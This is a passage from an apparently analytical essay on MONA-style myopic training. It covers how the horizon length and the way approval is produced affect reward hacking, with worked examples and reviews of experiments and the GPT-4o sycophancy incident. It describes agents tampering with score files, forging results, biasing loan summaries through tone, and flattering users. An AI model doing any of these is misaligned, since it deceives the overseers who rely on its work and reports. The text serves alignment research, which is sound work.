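This sum contains M + 1 rewards, so it includes two when M = 1. Yet they describe the value-iteration algorithm as fully myopic training when M = 1 and as ordinary RL when M equals the length of the episode. Heath avoids the ambiguity by summing exactly h terms, which matches the definition of h used here.

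The value-iteration algorithm also differs from the formula in adding approval to every reward, instead of once after the window. If approval predicts all future payoff, adding it at each of h steps can count the same payoff up to h times. This error made far-sighted agents prefer detours when their trainers also looked ahead.

Under a cut-off, an action gets no direct credit for rewards beyond its window, but those rewards can still affect it indirectly because they fall within the windows of the next few actions. They shape which of those later actions the agent learns to take, and this changes what the present action earns inside its own window. Farquhar and colleagues call this a "complicated coupling" whose effects are hard to predict but "likely more benign than straightforward optimization". The details are easy to get wrong, and they thank the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda for finding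 a subtle problem in their earlier descriptions of the method, without saying what it was.

### Two three-step examples

Suppose an agent has a three-step job and a horizon of two steps, with no approval and no discounting. Honest work gives rewards of 0.1, 1 and 0 over the three steps. The agent can instead spend the first step getting edit access to the file that records its scores, which gives a reward of 0. It can then either make an ordinary repair to the file, which gives 1.2 at the second step and 0 at the third, or prepare false entries, which gives 0 at the second step and 3 at the third.

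The first action's window covers the first two rewards, so honest work earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The value of the set-up depends on what the agent is expected to do next. If the second action is also expected to maximise reward in the first window, it will be the repair, and the set-up earns 0 + 1.2 = 1.2. This is more than honest work earns, so the agent gets the access. At the second step, however, the window covers the second and third rewards, over which the false entries earn 3 and the repair earns 1.2. The agent therefore makes the false entries, completing a three-step hack with a horizon of two.

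If the credit instead reflects what the agent actually does at the second step, the set-up earns 0 + 0 = 0, because the agent will prepare the false entries and their payoff lies outside the first window. Honest work earns 1.1, so the coupling prevents the hack here.

In a second job, the agent has to write a report. Honest work gives a reward of 0.1 at the first step. The agent can then hand the report in, which gives 1 at the second step and 0 at the third, or check it thoroughly, which gives 0.2 and then 2. The agent can also take a shortcut by copying an old report and disguising it, which gives 0, 0.8 and 0 over the three steps.

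After honest work, an agent with a horizon of two (h = 2) will check the report, because 0.2 + 2 is more than 1. But the 2 falls outside the first action's window. If the credit reflects what the agent actually does, honest work earns only 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the agent takes the shortcut for 0.8. Choosing the larger delayed reward at the second step therefore reduces the credit for honest work at the first. An agent at h = 1 avoids the shortcut because 0.1 is more than 0, and an agent at h = 3 avoids it because 2.3 is more than 0.8.

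The table gives the total observed reward for each kind of agent, including one that makes a two-step plan and sticks to it.

| Agent | Job with the score file | Job with the report |
|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | Works: 1.1 | Works, hands in at once: 1.1 |
| h = 2, sticks to its first plan | Gets access, makes the repair: 1.2 | Works, hands in at once: 1.1 |
| h = 2, makes a new plan at every step | Gets access, makes false entries: 3 | Works, checks: 2.3 |
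| h = 2, allows for its real later choices | Works: 1.1 | Copies: 0.8 |
| h = 3 | Gets access, makes false entries: 3 | Works, checks: 2.3 |

Economists have studied these three ways of planning since the 1950s, because people's preferences also shift over time. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) traces two of them to Robert Strotz. A pre-committer makes one plan at the start and keeps to it. A sophisticated planner cannot bind herself this way, so she chooses the best plan that she will actually follow. A naive planner makes the best plan at every moment and wrongly expects to carry it out. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), the naive planner is Alice, who does not foresee that she will want to stop at a doughnut shop once she is close to it. Beth has similar preferences but acts differently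 because she takes her future temptation into account.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) describes a person with present bias as a series of selves, each of whom makes one decision and then hands control to the next. This description is almost literally true of an agent trained with a moving window, because training pushes each action towards a different sum of rewards.

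### Discounting keeps plans consistent

An agent that discounts by a constant factor does not have this conflict with itself. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that if an agent always weights rewards by how far away they are, its plans stay consistent in every environment only when each further step multiplies the weight by the same factor, as the usual discount factor γ does. The third reward then counts γ times as much as the second, whether the agent is at the first step or the second. An agent with a moving window of two rewards ignores the third reward at the first step, but at the second step it weights the second and third rewards equally. Ordinary RL over a whole episode is also consistent, because every action gets credit for rewards up to the same final one.

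With discounting instead of a cut-off, the agent in the report job always starts with honest work, and it checks the report if γ is above 0.4. In the job with the score file, it works honestly if γ is below about 0.41 and hacks if γ is higher. Only discount factors between 0.4 and about 0.41 give the best outcome in both jobs. Discounting removes the odd result at h = 2 in the report job, but a large enough payoff could still make the agent hack.

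A moving window can also make an agent postpone a reward forever. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows while it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. For a naive agent with a horizon of two, waiting one more step always gives a larger reward than collecting now, so it never collects. With γ at 0.9 and no cut-off, an agent collects 3/4 at the third step. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious problems of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs, many of which search to a fixed depth, presumably because few games have rewards like these.

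A sophisticated agent cannot settle on waiting for ever, because collecting at once would earn it more than never collecting. It has two stable ways to behave. It can be ready to collect at every odd-numbered step, which earns it 1/2 immediately, or at every even-numbered step, which earns it 2/3 one step later. Two training runs with the same rewards and horizon could therefore end in different behaviour.

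Lattimore and Hutter also show that an agent loses little through inconsistency if its discount weights barely change from one step to the next. Adding a cut-off to ordinary discounting does little harm if the cut-off comes late enough. But ordinary discounting already gives little weight to rewards beyond a late cut-off, so the cut-off adds little protection against hacks.

### What the training algorithms do

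Value iteration produces the naive agent. The program starts with a value of zero for every state and updates the values h times. The last update determines the present action, with h − 1 rewards to follow, the update before it determines the next action, with h − 2 to follow, and so on. The agent takes one action, then uses the same values again in its new state, as if h rewards still lay ahead. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) defines the "h-greedy" policy this way, as the first action of the best plan for the next h steps.

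Farquhar and colleagues state that value iteration is equivalent to M-step myopia, and they rely on this equivalence to study intermediate horizons in Camera Dropbox. But their formula for M-step myopia takes its expectation over the policy the agent follows. If that means the agent's actual later choices, the two methods are not equivalent in general, and they lead to opposite first actions in the job with the score file. The agents in the Camera Dropbox sweep chose actions on the assumption that they would act optimally for the rest of each window, so the sweep did not include the coupling and cannot show whether it is benign.

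Policy-gradient training with a cut-off accounts for the agent's later behaviour. The algorithm adds up the h rewards that actually followed each action. Those rewards depend on what the agent did next, and its later actions are trained on their own windows. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the sophisticated planner's choices, even though nobody has programmed it to predict its own behaviour.

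*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) studies an agent that has to decide when to stop, for example when to sell an asset. It describes a way to retrain a naive agent repeatedly so that it accounts for its own inconsistency. In a problem with T periods, the agent's choices match those of a sophisticated agent after at most T − 1 rounds of retraining, because each round corrects at least one more step. Policy-gradient training has no such guarantee, because it changes all the steps at once by small amounts.

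These small changes can make performance rise and then fall. Suppose the agent in the report job starts as a language model that does honest work but hands in its report unchecked 90% of the time. Honest work then earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02 within the first window, compared with 0.8 for copying. As the agent learns to check more often at the second step, the total reward rises from 1.22 to 1.55. By then it checks 37.5% of its reports, and honest work earns only 0.8 within the first window, the same as copying. If it learns to check any more often, copying earns more within that window, so the agent switches to copying at the first step and the total falls to 0.8. The training curve would show a sudden decline even though the reward function had not changed.

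Ignoring the agent's real later choices can also lower its return. In *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Efroni, Dalal and colleagues describe an agent that can stay off a tightrope, for a reward of 0, or step onto it and try to cross. Suppose crossing gives a reward of 1, and hesitating on the rope leads to a fall and a reward of −1. The best two-step plan is to step on and walk across. But if a cautious update makes each of these actions only 10% likely, the agent steps on 10% of the time and, once on the rope, falls 90% of the time. Its expected return drops from 0 to 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.08.

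The paper proves that moving a policy any part of the way towards the best single-step change cannot make it worse, but moving it part of the way towards a plan of two or more steps can. Single-step changes are safe because each is judged by what the current policy would do next. Basing credit on the agent's real later actions also helps on the tightrope. Stepping onto the rope would earn −0.8, so training would discourage that step until the agent could cross reliably.

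### When a longer window earns less

A longer window can lower the agent's return even if the agent makes only one choice and so cannot change its plan. In Farquhar and colleagues' counterexample, the agent chooses between an upper and a lower path. Lindner recalled the rewards for Filan, and they add up to the totals in the paper:

| | Upper path | Lower path | Agent chooses | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
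| Rewards at each step | 1, −10, 100 | −1, 10, −100 | | |
| h = 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| h = 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| h = 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

The one-step agent does well by luck, because the first reward happens to favour the right behaviour and the second does not. Lindner said this example had proved very powerful. His team had spent some time looking for a general theorem about horizons, but found no set of assumptions they were happy with. The least bad option was to assume that an agent is unlikely to find reward hacks by accident, for instance because a random policy would rarely do so.

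Filan suggested assuming instead that each reward tends to resemble the one before it. The first two rewards would then usually predict distant rewards better than the first alone, and cases like the counterexample would be rare. Lindner preferred this to his team's own ideas, but neither worked out the details. The assumption would make it more likely that a longer window raises observed reward, but we can infer little from it about hacks, which often involve a small loss of reward followed by an unusually large gain.

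Efroni and colleagues prove a firmer result for agents that also use a forecast of the return beyond the window. If the forecast is the exact return some policy would get from there on, an agent that replans at every step does at least as well as that policy, whatever its horizon h. Their proof also implies that the agent does at least as well as it would by following one h-step plan and then switching to that policy. This guaranteed minimum never falls as h grows, although the agent's actual return can. In the counterexample, an accurate forecast of the third reward would send the two-step agent along the upper path.

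For MONA, this policy could be the overseer's own way of doing the task, so the result extends the one-step guarantee about experts to longer horizons. Like that guarantee, the result covers only observed reward.

### Is the coupling benign?

A naive agent gives each action the highest score it could earn within the window. The agent's real later choices can only match that score or fall short of it. The coupling therefore never adds to an action's credit, and it reduces the credit of actions after which the agent will give up reward inside the window for reward beyond it. This discourages the set-up in the job with the score file, where the reward beyond the window comes from a hack, but it also discourages honesty in the report job, where that reward comes from careful work.

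This supports the judgement of Farquhar and colleagues where preparing a hack means giving up reward and honest work is rewarded steadily. Where honest work also requires patience, the coupling can lead an agent into a hack that extends beyond its window. Suppose the copied report also contains a forged endorsement, which brings another 3 at the last step. The 3 lies outside the first window, so it doesn't change the agent's first choice. The agent still prefers copying, by 0.8 to 0.3, and then receives the 3. A naive agent with the same horizon would prefer to start with honest work, by 1.1 to 0.8. A one-step agent would also start with honest work, and neither would reach the hack.

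An overseer who understood that a checked report would bring 2 could prevent this by adding that amount to its approval at the end of the first window. Honest work would then score 2.3, against 0.8 for the alternative. The danger comes from good long-term results that the overseer fails to foresee, because the agent is drawn towards them at later steps but gets no credit for them at earlier ones.

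The causal diagrams used to prove the theorem about MONA's incentives would not reveal this problem, because they cover one action and hold the agent's later policy fixed. At h = 2, no path leads from the first action through the third reward to a reward that counts. The third reward has its effect through training, which changes how the agent behaves at the second step.

There is almost no experimental evidence on the coupling. The neural-network experiments in *MONA* compared one-step training with ordinary RL but tested no horizons in between. Heath trained neural-network agents at h = 4 in Camera Dropbox and saw no sustained hacking. However, the runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the agents failed the task. Heath leaves larger horizons to future work. A useful test would be to train agents at many horizons on the rewards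 that actually follow their actions, and compare them with value-iteration agents at the same horizons.

### Setting up a hack by accident

Even without the coupling, an agent can carry out a hack longer than its window if the first steps happen to bring short-term reward. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the agent then needs to look ahead only far enough to find the remaining steps. The naive agent in the score file example does this after getting edit access to make an innocent repair.

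If a hack takes L steps and pays off at the last one, an agent with horizon h must take the first L − h steps for some other reason. Suppose L is 10 and each of those steps has an independent one-in-ten chance of being the agent's best choice on other grounds. The chance that the agent reaches the point where the payoff falls within its horizon is one in a billion at h = 1, one in a million at h = 4 and one in ten at h = 9. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Farquhar and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a myopic agent would find and exploit a long hack in the real world without planning for it.

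The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the overseer's approvals of different steps are independent. The early steps of a real hack may all be things that agents have good reasons to do, such as gaining access to files, installing tools or taking over a colleague's task. An overseer who approves of one such step will probably approve of the next. Lindner acknowledged to Filan that it is an open question whether people's systematic biases sometimes reward steps that prepare for a hack, though he expected that they usually would not.

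### Step size and the shortest hack

A trainer can give each action credit for more of what follows by lengthening the horizon or enlarging the step. Suppose an agent makes forty tool calls. The trainer can treat each call as a step and use h = 4, or treat each group of four calls as one step and use h = 1. In both cases an action gets credit for rewards from at most four calls, but the two arrangements have different effects.

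With a moving window, every call gets credit for the same number of calls, and each window overlaps the next. With fixed groups, the first call in a group gets credit for four calls and the last for only one. No call in a group gets credit for rewards after the group ends, so those rewards cannot influence an earlier call through a later one. If the agent can tell where it is in the group, the coupling disappears, just as it does when an episode has a fixed end. MONA's guarantee then applies to whole groups. In the job with the score file, an agent trained on the first two steps as one group would get the access and make the repair, because it would have no reason to prepare the false entries in the second step.

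Fixed groups are less flexible, since good work that crosses from one group to the next gets credit only through approval. They also require someone to judge four calls at once. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that several separate steps are harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because the agent can respond to what happens between steps. They add that a very long single step is also very hard to evaluate. Lindner also told Filan that after many steps an agent may have reached a situation that people do not understand, and that people may then trust the numerical reward more and their own judgement less.

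Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely shorter than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. A weak agent might still be able to take long steps. They expect that the limit could severely constrain a strongly superhuman agent, but they do not know how severely.

The same uncertainty affects the horizon, because the longest safe horizon depends on the length of the shortest hack. Better approval widens the safe range by making short horizons more useful, as it did in Camera Dropbox, but it doesn't make long horizons safer.

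A designer can measure how well agents perform at each horizon, but the length of the shortest hack is much harder to establish. If testers find a hack that takes twelve steps and no shorter one, they know only that the shortest takes twelve or fewer. The shortest hack can also get shorter as agents improve. An agent that learns to write a script can do in one call what used to take it ten, so a horizon that was safe for an earlier model may not be safe for its successor.

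Even a correct figure would not be enough. The score-file hack takes three steps, but an agent with a horizon of two still completes it because it takes the first step for another reason. A safe horizon has to be shorter than the part of the hack that remains after any steps the agent would take anyway. For the score file, two steps remain, so only h = 1 is safe.

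## How must approval be produced for a short horizon to protect?

A one-step agent learns whatever foresight the overseer's approval reflects. If the overseer waits to see an action's results before scoring it, later rewards count towards that action, and the proof that MONA removes the incentive to control later events no longer applies.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues rule out several ways of scoring steps automatically from what happened after them, but they allow very expensive forecasts, even those that involve tournaments or entire research projects. The agent may also explain its action before the overseer scores it. This gives the agent more scope for a single-step hack, because the explanation only has to persuade her.

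### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The examples below mostly use the assistant that writes tests and then a program to pass them.

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself, and approves of the action if it would help her. A trivial test would not help her write a correct program, so it gets little approval. Single-step hacks remain possible, such as making poor tests look thorough. The agent also gets no credit for a good step that she could not follow up.
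2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. She can then approve of plans that she understands but could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they put the approval in their main experiments in this category. A multi-step hack can get through if she correctly expects a high reward but is wrong about how the agent will get it.
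3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality in a summary and bet on a high reward. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing it was there.
4. The overseer finishes the task herself, in an accurate simulator or in the real world, and bases her approval on the reward she gets. This excludes hacks that she is very unlikely to complete. But the agent can take the first step of a hack and nudge her into completing it by accident.
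5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases her approval on the result. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary RL. Otherwise, the agent at least gets no credit for hacks that depend on something missing from the simulator.
6. The agent finishes the real episode, and the overseer calculates approval from the rewards that followed. Every multi-step hack that ordinary RL would reinforce is possible again.

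When approval is calculated from the later rewards in the real episode, it equals γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …. Adding the immediate reward r₀ gives the full return G, which ordinary RL uses. A trainer could therefore truthfully report a horizon of one and still be running ordinary RL.

An overseer's approval depends on whether she predicts her own work or does it, even though her skills are the same. Suppose she always writes honest programs, and they pass 99% of trivial tests but only 80% of thorough ones. If she runs her program and uses the pass rate as approval, trivial tests score 0.99 and thorough tests score 0.80. If she asks which tests would help her write a correct program, she prefers the thorough ones. Running the program makes the flawed reward part of her approval, which creates an incentive to write easy tests.

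Farquhar and colleagues expect observed reward to rise and safety to fall as approval depends more on outcomes. They left it to others to test this across the whole range in a realistic task.

### The frozen partner

They did test one outcome-dependent method, on the loan task. The agent still had a horizon of one, but a frozen copy of a language model read its summary and decided whether to grant the loan. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary, replacing approval from a monitor that checked for references to nationality.

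The hack came back when the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries and the frozen model responded to that tone. The nationality swap from the main experiment confirmed this.

An example from an agent trained with ordinary RL shows how little the wording has to change. The applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When the application described her as English, the agent wrote that she had very little disposable income, which needed careful consideration. In other summaries, the agent made an applicant look worse by pointing out missing information, such as a credit history.

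Freezing the partner was meant to prevent the agent from coordinating with its future self, since a frozen model cannot learn to read a code. But the agent can still learn to exploit the partner's predictable reactions, such as its tendency to reject applicants who sound risky.

With an honest summary, the average reward in this task is at most 0.4. If a slanted tone led the frozen model to the rewarded decision 90% of the time, the average would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Because the agent receives that reward as approval for the summary, it can learn the slant without credit from later steps. The two-step hack therefore becomes a single-step hack, which a short horizon cannot prevent.

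The frozen partner was harmful because the reward for its decisions was flawed. If the researchers had scored those decisions by whether income exceeded expenses, the agent would have gained nothing by conveying nationality. But then they would have had a good measure of the outcome and much less need for a short horizon.

### Learning to predict approval

An overseer cannot score millions of steps, so a practical system would probably use a model to predict her approval. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. He fitted two simple classifiers to moves sampled from recorded episodes. One estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so a move with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 would get 0.5.

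In the best run with learned approval, Heath saw no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. The average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent gets by wandering for all 50 moves.

These results cannot show whether learned approval is safe. The runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps instead of about a million. If a training step is one move, the best run, at 1,536 steps, covered only about 31 full-length episodes. Blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes takes a long series of correct moves, and an agent that rarely pushes in even one box has little chance of discovering that series. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

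Most of the settings also had only one training run. If one run in five ended in hacking, a single run would show no hacking 80% of the time. Two more comparisons would help explain the result. Training an ordinary RL agent for the same 1,536 steps would show whether any agent learns to hack that quickly. Training a MONA agent with exact approval for 1,536 steps would show how much of the poor performance came from the classifiers and how much from the short training. Heath compares his best run with figures from the million-step experiments, which can't settle either question.

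His design also assumes that someone can label hacks. This removes much of MONA's appeal, since it is meant for overseers who cannot recognise them. A classifier that penalises known hacks might also make ordinary RL safer, so any benefit would not necessarily come from the horizon. Without such labels, a trainer might be tempted to fit the approval model to observed reward. The model would then learn to give high approval to blocking the camera, because blocking it leads to high rewards.

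### The judge who foresees the reward but not the route

Outcomes can also influence training through a human's forecast. Filan put this objection to Lindner, drawing on an argument against myopic training by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Lindner agreed that a multi-step hack could be the best policy even for a myopically trained agent. But he thought training was unlikely to find it, because each small change along the way would also have to look good to the judge.

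Filan then described a case in which each small change does look good. An AI makes chemicals for him to assess, and by chance one is slightly toxic and makes him feel pleasantly woozy. He imagines trying it, predicts that he will give it a thumbs-up, and so gives it one now. Training then favours chemicals that cloud his judgement a little more. Filan admitted that the story was unrealistic, but Lindner conceded that he had no argument against it. He thought the future reward was leaking into the present approval.

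They then agreed that the danger depends on what the judge knows. The table shows how this applies to the test-writing assistant, assuming honest work can earn 6 and the hack can earn 20.

| What the judge foresees | Approval of thorough tests | Approval of a trivial test | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the high reward nor the trick | 6 | 0 | Thorough tests |
| The high reward but not the trick | 6 | 20 | The trivial test |
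| Both the high reward and the trick | 6 | 0 | Thorough tests |

A judge who learns more about the future can therefore become more dangerous before she becomes safer. Lindner expected this partial knowledge to be rare. He could not think of a convincing story in which someone could predict the result very well but did not realise that the route to it was bad.

Filan gave the example of an AI that might set up a company, write a program or ask another person to pursue some goal. The judge can check that the goal is sensible and that the company will probably achieve it, but she cannot predict how. A rule against approving such arrangements would be hard to apply, because many things pursue goals, including friends who are asked for help. Lindner agreed that approving something because it will produce a good score gives the outcome reward early. He called this the key problem in designing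 approval and said that his team had no general solution.

Lindner's reply is convincing for a judge who works through a plan step by step, because she cannot predict the result without thinking about the steps. It is less convincing when people delegate, since they often trust a contractor's results without knowing the contractor's methods. Similarly, an overseer who repeatedly sees the agent's strange plans earn high scores during training may start to approve of strange plans in general. Her approval would still be a forecast, but one based on past outcomes that may include hacks.

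Partial knowledge can cause harm even when it is uncommon. Suppose the judge foresees the reward but not the trick in a fraction *p* of cases, and gives the trivial test 0 in the others. The test's average approval is then 20*p*, which exceeds the 6 for honest work when *p* is above 30%. If the hack could earn 100, the threshold would be only 6%. Capping approval at 10 would raise the threshold to 60% however much the hack earned, so an overseer has good reason not to let approval grow in proportion to the reward she expects.

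Lindner also argued that a forecast has an advantage even when it includes the bad outcome. A judge who watches a simulation of herself taking the chemical and then approving of it would probably be suspicious, but a judge who has already taken it might not be. Filan replied that the same suspicion could lead her to reject an unusual business plan that would succeed.

Prediction markets are particularly vulnerable to this problem. Traders make money by correctly predicting the stated measure, and they have no reason to explain how the agent will achieve it. Lindner thought a market might still be safe if every trader was as unaware of the hack as the overseer. It might fail as soon as some traders noticed it, because their bets would raise the price.

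### Random errors and consistent errors

In Camera Dropbox, large random errors in the approval did surprisingly little harm at moderate horizons. Work on language models helps explain this result and why consistent errors are more dangerous. Suppose a judge gives each step 1 for approval or 0 for rejection, and at random wrongly approves 20% of bad steps and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. Good steps then earn 0.8 on average and bad steps 0.2. This gap of 0.6 is smaller than the gap of 1 under a perfect judge, so learning is slower, but training still favours good steps. If the judge instead approves every bad step that contains a certain phrase, the agent can learn to use the phrase and earn 1 every time.

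Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by training two small language models on sums with several decimal numbers. They deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models still improved, but less than they should have. When the word was "python", performance fell almost to zero. The models had learned to write something that looked like Python code and make up its output.

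*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Each answer in this experiment is a single step, so one-step training would offer no protection.

The initial error rate did not predict how much harm an error would do. In one test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one. When they changed it to accept wrong answers on only one side, the checker made fewer errors, but the models ended up worse. In the tests with trigger phrases, it mattered more whether the models already used the phrase and whether it tended to appear with correct answers. Phrases that were rare and usually came with wrong answers tended to disappear during training.

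This is worrying for multi-step hacks, whose early steps, such as getting access to files, may be common and often useful. If an overseer consistently rates such steps too highly, the agent will probably discover this.

The title of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) may therefore be too reassuring. The paper's controlled experiments used new random errors each time a problem came up in training, and the paper notes that such errors do not represent a checker's persistent blind spots. Even random errors can do serious damage. Gupta and Joshi report that one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors, but another model collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30%.

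A more powerful judge model does not reliably solve the problem. In the figures that Gupta and Joshi collected, a single symbol or a stock opening phrase made Llama-3-70B accept a wrong answer 81% of the time on average, and the much stronger GPT-4o 15% of the time. These are older models, but the survey found that larger judges were not reliably safer. A panel of judges also helps less than its size suggests. Nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth only about two independent votes. Nine independent judges would cut the typical random error to a third of a single judge's, but two would cut it only to about 71%.

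A judge can also get worse as the agent improves. In one case from the survey, a judge without access to the correct answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Testing the judge before training would not reveal this decline. Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect checker for one training step in ten mostly repaired the damage from milder errors, but the "python" error required the perfect checker every second step. An overseer could imitate this with occasional, much more careful reviews, as long as those reviews were also forecasts.

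### Judging plans before anyone carries them out

Several recent systems score plans without waiting for results. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write research plans. For each research goal, another model extracted ten requirements from a published paper, and a frozen copy of the original model checked the plan against them. The reward was based mainly on the share of requirements the plan met, and nobody ran the proposed experiments. In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals.

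The requirements reflect what past researchers learned from their results, so the approval contains information about outcomes. But the agent cannot change a published paper, and it gains nothing by trying to influence the experiments it proposes. Scoring plans against these requirements is therefore much safer than scoring them by what happens when the agent carries them out.

Single-step hacks were still a problem. Early in the project, training made the plans much longer, partly because a longer plan has more chances to meet a requirement and partly because language models tend to favour long answers. Goel and colleagues responded with a strict length limit. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperGym* that a model can also earn reward by paraphrasing the question if the question and the requirements come from the same part of a paper. They therefore took the questions from each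 paper's goal and background and the requirements from its methods and experiments. This reduced the leakage to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets.

The experts in the study by Goel and colleagues also judged the plans only by reading them, which can be misleading. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas written by either experts or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the scores for effectiveness:

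| Source of the idea | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The final difference in scores is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, but scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas. The researchers changed only details of the experiments, so the fall probably reflects the quality of the ideas. Reviewers had consistently overrated the model's ideas, and a one-step agent trained on their approval would learn to produce more of the kind of ideas they overrate.

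Ordinary users seem to have similar difficulties. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using AI assistants for everyday tasks, many participants trusted flawed plans for high-risk tasks. When participants helped revise plans that were already perfect, they tended to make the plans worse.

Other researchers use language models to judge plans, though not to train the agent. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) asks its judge whether the plan was a good strategy when the agent wrote it, and withholds what happened afterwards. One version of *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical plants, has a language model review each proposed set of commands before the plant receives them. The reviewer does not simulate the plant, and the paper warns that it may share the planner's mistakes because both use the same model.

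Showing judges how the model's earlier plans turned out could correct some of these errors, such as overrating its ideas. But this would be safe only if the judges saw the plans' true performance. If they saw only the observed reward, a successful hack would look like a good plan, and they would learn to approve of further hacks.

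## How does the horizon change an agent's influence on the people who judge it?

An agent trained on approval can influence the people who judge it by giving them false beliefs, putting them in a good mood or gradually changing what they want. Some of this influence increases approval within a single reply and some only after many, so short and long horizons lead to different failures.

### Flattery within one reply

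A short horizon cannot prevent flattery, because flattery is a single-step hack, and may even encourage it. If a user learns a month later that the business plan the chatbot praised was hopeless, her anger does not reduce the reward for the reply that misled her.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

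In the training that OpenAI describes, several reward signals are used to rate each reply, so the horizon is one turn. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had put more blame on the horizon. It said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Neither account compares models trained with and without the new signal, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the signal caused.

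The tests before launch had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The users seemed to like the model. But these measures were close to what training had just increased, so they were unlikely to reveal that observed reward and true performance had diverged. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the users' positive response.

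In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". The company could do this by asking people for their rating later, when they know how the advice turned out, which would not lengthen the optimisation horizon. Or it could lengthen the horizon by giving each reply credit for the user's satisfaction over many later conversations.

### Letting the judge see the consequences

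*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested the first approach by training chatbots to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one of three products or nothing. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose which of two conversations it preferred, and the chatbot learned from these choices.

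With immediate feedback, the customer judges the conversation straight after deciding. With hindsight feedback, the customer judges it after a simulator shows how the purchase turned out. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't use it to bias the prediction. In both cases, the chatbot is trained only on the judgement of that one conversation, but with hindsight feedback the customer knows more about the future when judging.

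Liang and colleagues measured true performance as the customer's utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best score is 1. The table gives the averages for chatbots built on Llama-2-7B, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is the RL algorithm used in the Camera Dropbox experiments, and DPO is a simpler method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

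| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

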